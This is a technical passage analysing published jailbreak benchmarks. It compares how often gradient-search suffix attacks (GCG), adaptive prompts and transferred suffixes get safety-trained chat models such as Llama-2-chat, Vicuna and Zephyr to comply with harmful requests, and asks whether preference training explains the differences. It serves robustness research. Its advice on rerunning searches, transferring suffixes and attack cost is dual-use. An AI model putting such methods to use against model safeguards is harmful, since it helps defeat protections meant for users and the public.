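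Lin and colleagues also note that developers often document their templates poorly. Only five of the open model families they studied came with a template configuration in their Hugging Face upload, and Vicuna wasn't among them. Anyone testing Vicuna therefore has to supply the template separately, and a mistake in doing so could make the model look much less safe than it is, though the same mistake might have no visible effect on Llama-2-chat.

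### Which requests the researchers choose

AdvBench contains about 500 harmful instructions, but many are near-duplicates. Mazeika and colleagues removed these and counted 58 distinct behaviors. A result on 100 AdvBench requests therefore rests on fewer than 100 independent tests.

The direct-request rate, which is how often a model complies without any attack, also depends on the requests. For Vicuna 7B v1.5, Lin and colleagues measured 3% on 100 AdvBench requests, while HarmBench reports 21.5% on its own 200. The judges also differed, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because Lin and colleagues used phrase matching, which more often counts too many successes than too few. In Wan and colleagues' test, it counted 27 successes that the human annotator had rejected and missed seven that the annotator had accepted. More likely, AdvBench's blunt requests are easier for Vicuna to classify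 as harmful than HarmBench's, though a difference in prompts could also contribute.

### The gap in the 2023 results

In the GCG tests that Zou and colleagues ran in 2023, the gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat depended heavily on the kind of suffix. When each request had its own suffix, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on Llama-2-chat, a gap of 43 points. The gap was only 14 points, 98% against 84%, when one universal suffix per model was tried on new requests. Llama-2-chat can therefore be described as much more robust than Vicuna or only somewhat more robust, even with the same models and benchmark.

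Zou and colleagues give no version number for their Vicuna, but in July 2023 it can only have been an early version built on Llama 1. The models compared therefore differ in their base model as well as their chat training.

The white-box results don't include direct-request rates, so it is unclear how many of the successful requests Vicuna would have carried out without a suffix. The number was probably small, because Lin and colleagues measured low direct-request rates on AdvBench. If the older Vicuna behaved like v1.5, the suffixes accounted for nearly all of its 99% success rate. Results on HarmBench need a much larger correction for requests that succeed without a suffix.

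### What HarmBench measured

Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to test many attacks and models under the same conditions. They used GPT-4 to summarize the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then hand-wrote requests for behavior that would break laws or widely held norms. They tried to remove requests that many people might make for harmless reasons, since a developer could reasonably want a model to answer those.

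The benchmark has 510 requests, of which 110 involve images. Of the 400 text requests, 200 are "standard" ones, which are short and self-contained, much like those in AdvBench. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text. The remaining 100 are "contextual" and come with supporting material, such as a profile of an invented person whom the model is asked to deceive.

For GCG, the team searched for a separate suffix for each request on each model. The model then answered by always choosing its most probable next token, so repeating the test would give the same answer. The team also sent every request without a suffix to measure the direct-request rate under the same conditions and the same judge.

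The table shows both rates, in percent, for the 200 standard requests. Averages over all 400 text requests are less useful here because they include the copyright requests, which count as fulfilled only if the model reproduces the protected text. A small model may be unable to do that even if it does not refuse.

| Model | Direct request | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 21.5 | 90.0 |
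| Zephyr 7B beta | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 50.5 | 85.5 |
| Starling 7B | 65.0 | 89.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0 | 80.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0 | 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 46.0 | 88.0 |

GCG's success rate is 55.5 points higher against Vicuna than against Llama-2-chat. If the 200 requests are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about four points either way for Vicuna and seven for Llama-2-chat, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. It isn't due to the base model either, because both models started from Llama 2. The gap is similar for the larger versions, with success rates of 87.0% against Vicuna 13B, 28.0% against Llama-2-chat 13B and 36.0% against Llama-2-chat 70B.

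The attack success rates of Zephyr and Vicuna differ by half a percentage point, or a single request. Judged by this measure alone, the two models are equally vulnerable.

Without a suffix, however, Zephyr carries out 166 of the 200 requests and Vicuna carries out 43. Under GCG, six of the eight models have an ASR between 80% and 91%, although their direct-request rates range from 14% to 83%. A high ASR can therefore come from a model that usually refuses direct requests or from one that seldom does.

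### Correcting for answers given without an attack

The simplest correction is to subtract the direct-request rate from the ASR, which gives the number of percentage points the attack adds. GCG adds 68.5 points on Vicuna, 34.5 on Llama-2-chat and 7.5 on Zephyr.

How often a model complies without a suffix limits how much an attack can raise its compliance rate. Zephyr complies with 83% of the requests without a suffix, so an attack can add at most 17 points. Llama-2-chat complies with none, so an attack can add up to 100. A small increase can mean either that the model's refusals are hard to break or that it refused few requests without a suffix.

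The share of refusals overturned corrects for this by dividing the added points by the percentage of requests that the model refused without an attack:

share = (ASR − direct-request rate) ÷ (100 − direct-request rate)

For Vicuna this is 68.5 ÷ 78.5, or about 87%. For Llama-2-chat it is 34.5 ÷ 100, or about 35%, and for Zephyr 7.5 ÷ 17, or about 44%. ("Refused" here covers every request that the model didn't carry out, including any where the answer was merely useless.)

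The next table applies both corrections to all eight models.

| Model | Requests refused without a suffix, out of 200 | Points added by GCG | Share of refusals overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 157 | 68.5 | 87 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 108 | 42.0 | 78 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 172 | 66.5 | 77 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 99 | 35.0 | 71 |
| Starling 7B | 70 | 24.0 | 69 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 34 | 7.5 | 44 |
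| Llama-2-chat 7B | 200 | 34.5 | 35 |
| Orca 2 7B | 118 | 15.0 | 25 |

Vicuna, Zephyr and Llama-2-chat rank differently on the three metrics because each metric measures something different. ASR measures how often an attacker who uses GCG gets a harmful answer. Zephyr and Vicuna are equally bad on ASR, and Llama-2-chat is much better. The added points measure how much the attacker gains from the search. The gain is smaller on Zephyr than on Llama-2-chat, and so small that the search is hardly worth running. The share of refusals overturned measures how often the attack defeats a model's refusals. Vicuna again does worst, but Zephyr is much closer to Llama-2-chat than to Vicuna.

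Orca 2's share, the lowest of all, understates how vulnerable the model is. Suffixes that the team had optimized on Vicuna and Llama-2-chat models succeeded on 82.4% of the standard requests when transferred to Orca 2 7B, compared with 56.0% for suffixes optimized on Orca 2 itself. The white-box search on Orca 2 therefore missed suffixes that work.

### How far to trust the corrected figures

Zephyr's 44% is the least certain of the three main results because it is based on only 34 refused requests. GCG raised the number of successes from 166 to 181, a net gain of 15. Changing a few of those verdicts would change the share considerably, and the HarmBench classifier's verdicts differ from people's on about one standard answer in 18. At that rate, it would misclassify roughly 11 of 200 answers in each test, though some of the errors would cancel out.

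The share of Zephyr's refusals that GCG overturned varies widely between HarmBench's two groups of requests. Mazeika and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the requests for developing attacks and defenses, and report separate results for the rest. On the 160 or so standard requests in the larger group, Zephyr's direct-request rate is 84.9% and its ASR is 88.7%, so GCG overturned only about 25% of its refusals. By subtraction, the share on the other 40 or so requests must have been around 90%. Vicuna's share on the larger group is 87%, the same as on the full set.

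The share is also a net figure, because a suffix can turn a refusal into compliance or confuse a model that would otherwise have complied. Mazeika and colleagues tested six other kinds of suffix attack on Zephyr, and all six had success rates between 78.6% and 82.7%, slightly below the 83.0% for requests with no suffix. Jain and colleagues saw something similar when they made GCG search for suffixes that read more like natural text. As they gave this second goal more weight, the attack soon did worse than requests with no suffix.

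With GCG, Zephyr failed to carry out 19 of the 200 requests. If all 19 were among the 34 it had refused at first, the suffixes overturned 15 refusals, which gives the 44%. If none were, the suffixes overturned all 34 refusals but caused 19 new failures. The true share of refusals overturned could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 100%. For Vicuna, the same reasoning gives a range of 87% to 100%. Llama-2-chat's share is exactly 34.5%, because it had carried out none of the requests at first, so the suffixes could not cause new failures.

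The figures give no firm evidence that Zephyr's refusals are more robust than Vicuna's. They suggest that Zephyr's refusals are no more robust than Llama-2-chat's, but this comparison is imperfect because the two percentages cover different requests. The 34 requests that Zephyr refuses are presumably among the most blatant in the set, while Llama-2-chat refuses all 200, including the milder ones. It would be fairer to compare the models on the 34 requests that both refuse, but that requires results for each request instead of overall percentages.

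The contrast between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat rests on many more refusals, but it may not extend to other kinds of request. On HarmBench's 100 contextual requests, which come with supporting material, Vicuna 7B complied with 52% directly and 80% with GCG, and Llama-2-chat 7B with 3% and 58%. The increases equal 58% and 57% of the requests each model had first refused. This similarity could be partly chance, since Vicuna had refused only 48 requests. For the 13B versions, the shares were further apart, at 79% and 54%. Even so, the large difference of 87% against 35% holds for short, self-contained requests and shrinks for contextual ones.

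Vicuna and Zephyr reach almost the same ASR on the standard requests for different reasons. GCG overturned most of Vicuna's many refusals, while Zephyr refused few of the requests even without an attack. If both models had refused every direct request, and GCG had overturned their refusals at the net rates measured for each, Vicuna's ASR would have fallen only from 90% to 87%, still far above Llama-2-chat's 34.5%. Zephyr's would have fallen from 90.5% to 44%, closing most of its gap with Llama-2-chat.

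## How much of the gap depends on the strength of the attack

GCG succeeded against Llama-2-chat on 34.5% of HarmBench's 200 standard requests and failed on the other 131. If no working suffix exists for most of those 131, Meta's training removed a weakness that Vicuna still has. If suffixes exist but GCG did not find them, the training only made the weakness harder to exploit.

As Carlini and colleagues argued, a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe. A GCG run tests roughly a quarter of a million of the 10⁹⁰ or so possible 20-token suffixes, so it can miss one that works. Apart from judging errors, a suffix attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of requests for which a working suffix exists.

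### Reconciling the figures for Llama-2-chat 7B

Two papers from 2024 help explain why the published rates for this model differ so much. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, reran GCG and compared it with their own search. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tailored an attack to each model. The table compares both papers' results with the earlier ones.

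| Source | Requests | Attack | Judge | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | GCG, one suffix per request | HarmBench classifier | 34.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | GCG, one suffix per request | HarmBench classifier | 44 |
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | GCG, one suffix per request | Reasonable attempt to comply | 56 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | GCG, universal suffix | HarmBench classifier | 20.0 |
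| Li and colleagues | Standard HarmBench requests | GCG, universal suffix, average of ten runs | HarmBench classifier | 56.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 510 from AdvBench | GCG, universal suffix, average of ten runs | HarmBench classifier | 26.7 |
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | GCG, universal suffix | Reasonable attempt to comply | 84 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Adaptive attack | GPT-4, top score only | 100 |
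| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Adaptive attack | Refusal phrases | 90 |

The choice of judge probably accounts for much of the difference between 56% and 44%. Li and colleagues used the same requests and default search settings as Zou and colleagues, but scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier. The output exactly matched the target string for 60% of the requests. So in at least 16 cases out of 100, the model began its answer with the target string and the classifier still recorded a failure. A more lenient judge might well have passed some of those answers.

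The remaining step, from 44% to 34.5%, comes with different requests but the same judge. With samples of 100 and 200 requests, chance could explain either step alone, but not the full drop from 56% to 34.5%.

The adaptive attack places the request inside a long human-written prompt and adds a suffix found by search, so the attacker controls far more of the message than 20 tokens. On Llama-2-chat, the prompt alone never succeeded, an intermediate version with a suffix search succeeded on 50% of the requests, and the full version succeeded on 100%. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept Meta's safety instructions in the system prompt throughout, which should have made the model harder to attack.

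The main judge was GPT-4, which scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The second was Zou and colleagues' list of refusal phrases. With two further judges, Llama-3-70B and Llama Guard 2, the success rates were 100% and 88%, or 50 and 44 of the 50 requests, so the choice of judge matters little here. However, the result doesn't prove that a suffix alone would work on all 50.

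The results for universal suffixes are harder to reconcile. On HarmBench's standard requests, with the same classifier, Mazeika and colleagues measured a 20.0% success rate for GCG, while Li and colleagues measured an average of 56.9% over ten runs, the lowest of which reached 33.0%. Search effort can't easily explain the higher rate, because Li and colleagues tested only 20 candidates per step in these runs, against GCG's usual 512. The system prompt or chat template may have differed, but only a rerun under both set-ups would show whether that was the cause.

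The choice of requests has no consistent effect either. HarmBench looks harder to attack than AdvBench when each request gets its own suffix (34.5% success against 44%), but much easier when all requests share one suffix (56.9% against 26.7%).

With an improved search, Li and colleagues found a single universal suffix that succeeded against Llama-2-chat on 174 of the 200 standard HarmBench requests (87.0%). GCG had succeeded on 69. If the two set-ups are comparable, working suffixes exist for at least 105 of the 131 requests on which GCG failed. The success rate on Vicuna is 90.0% on the same benchmark, so most of the measured gap seems to reflect how hard it is to find suffixes that work on Llama-2-chat.

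### How much luck a single run involves

GCG draws its candidates at random, so two runs with identical settings produce different suffixes. Li and colleagues ran the universal search ten times per model to measure the effect. For AdvBench, they optimized one suffix per run on 10 requests and tested it on the other 510. The table gives success rates for plain GCG, in percent.

| Model | AdvBench: average | AdvBench: worst run | AdvBench: best run | HarmBench: average | HarmBench: worst run | HarmBench: best run |
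|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 26.7 | 0.4 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 21.0 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 13.5 | 64.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 56.5 | 34.5 | 92.2 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 90.5 |

On Llama-2-chat 7B, the worst AdvBench suffix worked on about two requests out of 510 and the best on about 285. A researcher who ran the search only once could have reported either number. Llama-2-chat's best run is also about level with Mistral's average, so comparing the best run on Llama-2-chat with a typical run on Mistral could show little or no gap between the models.

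Zou and colleagues' 84% is higher than the best of these ten runs. They used a larger search, optimized on 25 requests instead of 10, and judged the answers more leniently. The improved search reached 86.9% in its best AdvBench run under the stricter judge, so a suffix that works on that large a share of requests does exist.

An attacker can exploit this variation by running the search again whenever it fails. If every request had the same 34.5% chance of success on each run, and the runs were independent, then five runs would succeed at least once with probability

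1 − (1 − 0.345)⁵ ≈ 0.88.

That is close to the 90% that GCG reaches on Vicuna in one run. But 34.5% is an average over 200 requests, and some are surely harder than others. If half had a 60% chance per run and the other half 9%, the average would be the same, but after five runs the attacker would have succeeded on 99% of the easy half and 38% of the hard half, or 68% overall. In the extreme case, where 34.5% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, extra runs would not raise the success rate.

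The 88% is therefore an upper bound. The total is lower if some requests are harder than others, because extra runs on an easy request mostly repeat a success the attacker already has.

A different attack on Llama-2-chat 7B gives an idea of how large the shortfall can be. Andriushchenko and colleagues quote results for a method that rewords requests persuasively, which succeeded on 46% of requests with one attempt and 92% with ten. If all requests were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have succeeded on 99.8%, leaving 0.2% of requests unbroken instead of 8%. The same may not hold for GCG, which fails for other reasons.

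### Orca 2 and misleading gradients

In HarmBench, GCG's white-box search clearly failed on one model, Orca 2 7B. It had a success rate of 56.0%, compared with 82.4% for suffixes that Mazeika and colleagues transferred from four other models, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat and Vicuna.

This is the opposite of what we would expect, because an attacker who can compute gradients on the target model has more information than one who can't, and the white-box search could also have found any suffix that works by transfer.

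Other searches run directly on Orca 2 7B did even worse. AutoPrompt succeeded 40.5% of the time, GBDA 40.9%, PEZ 45.1% and the universal version of GCG 46.3%. When asked directly, the model complied with 41.0% of the requests. But the model was not robust, since an attack that starts from human-written prompts succeeded 97.5% of the time.

The transferred suffixes also raise the share of Orca 2's refusals that are overturned from 25%, the lowest of the eight models, to about 70%. This is similar to the white-box figures for OpenChat and Starling.

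A similar problem has long been known in image classifiers. Some defences make the gradient flat, random or misleading without removing the images that fool the classifier, so an attack that follows the gradient fails and the classifier looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which Mazeika and colleagues cite, covers this problem. A common warning sign is that a transferred attack succeeds more often than the white-box one, as happened with Orca 2.

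The comparison is limited because nobody built a gradient-hiding defence into Orca 2. Its gradients may just happen to be a poor guide for the search. Or Orca 2 may rarely begin an answer with the target string even when it complies, in which case the search was optimising for an unnatural opening. The final losses would help distinguish these explanations, since a high loss would suggest that the search got stuck and a low loss would suggest that the target was badly chosen.

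Llama-2-chat doesn't show the same warning sign. The transferred suffixes succeeded on only 16.8% of requests to the 7B version, even though that model was one of the four used to find them. Among the open models with both scores, the white-box attack succeeded less often than transfer on standard requests only for the two sizes of Orca 2. A higher transfer score shows that the white-box search failed, but a lower one doesn't show that it worked, because both attacks may have failed.

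Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence on Llama-2-chat's gradients. They compare the mismatch between GCG's gradient estimates and the real effects of token swaps to the mismatch an attacker faces when using a substitute model's gradients because the target classifier's are secret. They then improved the gradient estimates while keeping the number of exact tests the same. The table shows success rates on 100 AdvBench requests, with one suffix per request, and the GPU time per suffix.

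| Model | GCG, short search | GCG, full search | Improved gradients, short search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 38% (3 min) | 44% (85 min) | 68% (3 min) |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 33% (6 min) | 40% (170 min) | 52% (6 min) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 74% (3 min) | 92% (85 min) | 93% (3 min) |

On Mistral, testing more candidates makes up for poor gradients, so the full search does about as well as the one with better gradients. On Llama-2-chat 7B, 28 times as much compute gains six points, while better gradients gain 30 with no extra compute. The gap between the two models therefore widens from 36 points to 48 with the longer search, but shrinks to 25 with better gradients. The comparison did not include Vicuna, but Mistral is a reasonable substitute because the two have similar GCG scores on HarmBench.

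Even perfect optimization of the target string would not make every attack on Llama-2-chat succeed. With the improved search, 87% of the outputs matched the target exactly, but the classifier counted only 68% as successes. For Mistral, the figures were 94% and 93%. So Llama-2-chat quite often writes the compliant opening but doesn't go on to provide what was requested. Part of its measured robustness comes from what it writes after the opening, which GCG's loss doesn't cover.

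### The cost of an attack

The difference in success rates between two models is largest when an attack is strong enough to break one but too weak to break the other. In Zou and colleagues' single-request tests, the success rate was higher on Vicuna than on Llama-2-chat by 4 percentage points with GBDA, 11 with PEZ, 50 with AutoPrompt and 43 with GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues' full attack reached 100% on both Vicuna 13B and Llama-2-chat 13B, as judged by GPT-4.

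The remaining difference between the models is how much effort an attack takes. On Vicuna 13B, the human-written prompt succeeded 98% of the time without a suffix search. On Llama-2-chat, it succeeded 0% of the time at all three sizes, and attacks worked only with the search. Safety training therefore blocked the easiest attack, which matters if most would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the hardware to run a search.

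Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes per suffix for a 7B model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, one pass over the 200 standard requests takes about 67 GPU-hours, and five passes take about 333. If every run lasts the full 20 minutes, the attacker spends an average of 58 minutes per success on Llama-2-chat and 22 on Vicuna. This factor of 2.6 is a rough estimate and probably too low, since a search on a model that is easy to attack can stop early.

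The amount of computation required depends heavily on the method. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 search steps per run and tested one suffix per step, so a run tests far fewer suffixes than GCG does. It isn't always faster, because GCG can process many candidates at once. On Llama-3-Instruct-8B, a later safety-trained model from Meta, 4,000 steps of the adaptive attack took 20.9 minutes on an A100, about as long as GCG takes to produce one suffix. But fewer than a tenth of the requests needed that many steps, and most needed fewer than 200, or roughly one minute.

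A model that takes more computation to break by search can also remain weak against attacks that don't resemble the search. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B, against GCG suffixes. GCG could no longer reach a low loss on it and succeeded on none of the 200 standard requests. An attack in which another language model writes and refines ordinary-looking prompts still succeeded on 76.5%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on R2D2 after changing the form of the prompt, and warn that testing with even a large set of fixed attacks can considerably overestimate a model's robustness.

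## Whether preference training explains the gap

Meta trained Llama-2-chat on comparisons between answers, while LMSYS trained Vicuna only on example answers, so preference training is an obvious possible cause of the gap. There is a sound mathematical reason why it could make working suffixes harder to find, and Meade and colleagues found a large difference between models whose developers had used it for safety and those whose developers had not. But suffix attacks succeeded about as easily on some preference-trained models as on Vicuna, and the few studies that changed only the training method, or nearly so, found small effects or none.

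### Why training on comparisons might help

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers. If the example is a refusal, the loss is the negative logarithm of the refusal's probability, so the loss is close to zero for a model that nearly always refuses.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and it complies with a given request one time in a thousand. The SFT loss on that request is about 0.001. Making compliance another thousand times rarer would lower the loss by only about 0.001, so SFT hardly pushes the model in that direction. But the same change would matter a great deal to an attacker, because it would raise GCG's starting loss by 6.9.

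DPO's loss includes the rejected answer as well:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref the probability under the frozen reference copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the log-ratios.

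If the reference model refuses 80% of the time and complies the other 20%, and β is 0.1, DPO's loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.45 when the trained model complies one time in a thousand, and to 0.25 at one time in a million. DPO therefore keeps pushing compliance down long after SFT has almost stopped.

DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answers in its data, and GCG's target string may not be among them. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-ratio falls faster.

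RLHF leads to a similar result. The developer usually rewards the model for high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. DPO's loss comes from solving the same formula for the reward and substituting the result into a standard model of how people choose between two answers.

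For two answers to the same prompt, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. Suppose that the reference model complies with a harmful request at odds of 1 to 4, and that the refusal earns 6 more than the compliant answer, with β equal to 1. The new odds of compliance are

¼ × e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0006,

or about one in 1,600. The negative logarithm of the probability of complying rises from 1.6 to 7.4. GCG would have to undo that rise, which is a little smaller than the 7.6 in the earlier example of a search that needed about 150 extra steps.

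### Why a suffix can undo the advantage

The formula applies to each prompt separately, and a request followed by 20 strange tokens is a different prompt. A suffix can change both terms on the right-hand side. It may make the reference model more likely to comply, and the reward model may score answers to a half-garbled prompt quite differently.

Suppose a suffix raises the reference model's odds of compliance from 1:4 to 20:1. If the reward gap stays at 6, the trained model complies only about 5% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 2, it complies about 73% of the time.

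The formula also describes a perfectly trained model, but no developer can train on every prompt. A model's behavior on prompts unlike its training data depends on how well the training generalizes. The objective doesn't guarantee that the reward gap on plain requests also holds for prompts with suffixes.

The labels, rather than the formula, determine which answer earns the higher reward. The mathematics therefore supports only the claim that preference training can make a model more robust if the comparisons favour refusal and that preference persists when the suffix is added.

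### Meade and colleagues' 13 models

Meade and colleagues mainly studied transfer between models, but they also ran GCG directly on those models. They counted six of their 13 open models as preference-trained for safety: two sizes of Llama-2-chat, two sizes of Google's Gemma, and the alpha and beta versions of Starling 7B. The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, OpenChat 3.5 and MPT-7B-Chat. They also trained several models of their own, some on safe answers, to study fine-tuning more closely.

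They drew 25 requests at random from a smaller version of AdvBench that other researchers had curated for variety. They ran GCG three times on each model. Each run produced one 20-token suffix meant to work on all 25 requests, and they tested it on those same requests.

Each search could last up to 24 hours, and the average was about 1,730 steps, more than three times Zou and colleagues' 500. The attacked model then wrote up to 64 tokens, and Llama Guard judged whether the answer was harmful. The reported score is the success rate with the suffix minus the success rate for the same requests without it, with negative results set to zero.

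After 100 steps, the suffixes had added nothing on Llama-2-chat 7B or Starling 7B beta, but 40 points or more on the fine-tuned models in the same comparison, which included Vicuna 7B. After longer searches, the fine-tuned models still had higher average scores than the preference-trained ones, with one exception, a small model that the team had trained itself.

Llama-2-chat 13B was especially hard to attack. Its three suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 points. Two of them produced no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests.

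Each of the 25 requests counts for 4 percentage points. If the requests are treated as a random sample, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Using three suffixes doesn't reduce this error much, because all three are tested on the same requests. A difference of 10 points between two models would therefore mean little, but a difference between 0% and 40% is too large for the choice of requests to explain.

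Three runs are also few for a search that depends so much on luck. Li and colleagues' ten runs on Llama-2-chat 13B averaged 21.0% on AdvBench, so Meade and colleagues' average of 4 points may be low partly by chance.

The 100-step result measures how fast the search makes progress. It is a fair measure of an attacker's effort, but the difference between the two groups is likely to be large at that point. Zou and colleagues eventually found a universal suffix that worked on 84% of new requests to Llama-2-chat 7B, so a score of zero after 100 steps doesn't mean the model is immune.

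### What else differs between the two groups

The six preference-trained models come from three families. Models in the same family share much of their training, and Mazeika and colleagues found that attack success rates were very similar within families but varied widely between them. The evidence is therefore closer to three independent cases than to six.

Meade and colleagues also group the models by training method and safety aim together, and they note that several of the preference-trained models had undergone extensive human red teaming.

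The system prompts also differed. Meade and colleagues gave Llama-2-chat, Starling and OpenChat Meta's Llama 2 safety message, which tells the assistant to avoid harmful, dangerous or illegal content. Vicuna received its usual message, which doesn't mention harm. This difference may have widened the gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Gemma was among the resistant models despite having no system message, while attacks quickly succeeded against three models that the team fine-tuned from Llama 2 with Meta's message.

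Llama Guard did worse than the HarmBench classifier in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison of judges. Meade and colleagues checked it themselves on 256 answers to suffixes made for Vicuna and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, which is fairly good on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They didn't check whether harmful answers were relevant to the request. Llama Guard's errors make the exact scores uncertain, but they would have to be very lopsided to create a 40-point difference.

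### The same data with two training methods

Meade and colleagues also ran a much more controlled test. They took Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small base model cut down from a larger Llama model, and trained two versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, one with SFT and the other with DPO.

GCG progressed as fast on the DPO version as on the fine-tuned version, and the average final scores were similar. If preference training itself made suffixes harder to find, progress on the DPO version should have been slower. The DPO version is the exception mentioned above, the one preference-trained model that was as vulnerable as the fine-tuned ones.

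The team suggests that the model may have been too small, or the training data too limited, for DPO to work properly. This could happen, for example, if training produced only a small reward gap between refusing and complying, because under the formula the model would then stay close to its reference. They don't treat the result as settled, and they say that data and scale may matter alongside the training method.

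Some evidence suggests that size is not the explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although a 1.3B model is outside that range. Later work also used reinforcement learning to make a 1.5B model more robust to GCG. The obvious check is to repeat the pair at 7B with the same dataset.

Comparing the pair doesn't rule out a modest benefit from preference training. With 25 requests and three suffixes per model, a difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. But a benefit as large as the gap between Llama-2-chat and Vicuna at 100 steps would have been hard to miss.

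### Baichuan 2 and Zephyr

GCG succeeded on 80.5% of Mazeika and colleagues' standard requests to the 7B version of Baichuan 2, even though the model's reinforcement learning used a harmlessness reward, which ought to have made it robust.

Baichuan 2 13B is an even closer match for Vicuna 13B. With no suffix, Baichuan 2 complied with 12.5% of the requests and Vicuna with 13.5%. With GCG, both complied with 87.0%, so the attack overturned 85% of each model's refusals. Llama-2-chat 13B, which also had RLHF for safety, complied with only 28.0% under the same attack.

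Llama-2-chat and Baichuan 2 were both preference-trained for safety, but they differ greatly in their resistance to attack. Reinforcement learning with a harmlessness reward is therefore not enough to produce Llama-2-chat's resistance, though it may contribute. Baichuan's reward model may have been less accurate than Meta's, or its training prompts less varied. Baichuan 2 also started from a different base model.

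Zephyr tests a different claim, that training on comparisons makes a model robust whatever their content. Its DPO labels rewarded helpfulness and related qualities, which gave refusals no consistent advantage, so there was little reason to expect robustness. Zephyr complied with 83.0% of the requests when asked directly. This shows that preference training does not always make a model robust, but it is not evidence against preference training for safety.

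Meade and colleagues' scoring counts only the points a suffix adds, and the Zephyr results also show how this can mislead. Mazeika and colleagues also ran GCG with universal suffixes, and the table shows those results with both corrections applied.

| Model | Direct request (%) | Universal GCG suffix (%) | Points added | Share of refusals overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 21.5 | 85.2 | 63.7 | 81 |
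| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 57 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 50.5 | 70.8 | 20.3 | 41 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Starling 7B | 65.0 | 81.3 | 16.3 | 47 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 | −2 |

On Meade and colleagues' metric, Zephyr would score zero, the best possible result, even though it complied with more than four-fifths of the requests. Llama-2-chat, OpenChat and Starling would look about equally robust.

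### The conflict over Starling

Starling 7B is one of the most resistant models in Meade and colleagues' study but one of the least resistant in Mazeika and colleagues', where GCG succeeded on 89.0% of requests. The disagreement matters because the argument that preference training explains the gap is based on only three preference-trained families, and Starling is one of them.

The two teams may have tested different versions of Starling. Mazeika and colleagues don't name the version, but they cite the November 2023 release, which suggests they tested alpha. The zero after 100 steps was for beta. The difference in version can't be the whole explanation, because Meade and colleagues placed alpha in the resistant group too.

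The scoring accounts for much of the numerical difference. Starling complied with so many of Mazeika and colleagues' requests without any suffix that a universal suffix added only 16.3 percentage points. On a 25-request test, that gain would be about four requests, and a shorter search or an unlucky run could reduce it to zero.

But this arithmetic reconciles only the scores, not the models' behavior. Meade and colleagues describe three of their fine-tuned models as almost as safe as the preference-trained ones when asked directly, and Starling beta was one of the two preference-trained models in that comparison. So beta must have refused most direct requests in their test. Its score was low because the suffixes failed to overturn those refusals in the first 100 steps, not because a high rate of compliance with direct requests was subtracted. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues' universal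 suffixes overturned nearly half of the refusals they faced.

The safety message is the most likely remaining cause. Meade and colleagues put Meta's safety instructions into Starling's template, and a model given those instructions would be unlikely to comply with 65% of harmful requests. The choice of requests may also have contributed, since AdvBench's are blunter and easier to refuse than HarmBench's.

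The judges and answer lengths also differed, which could have widened or narrowed the gap. A 64-token limit may cut an answer off before it becomes harmful, or before a late refusal. In one of Meade and colleagues' published examples, a suffix made for Starling alpha led Starling beta to agree to a request about shoplifting and then give harmless tips on avoiding theft.

### Starling and OpenChat

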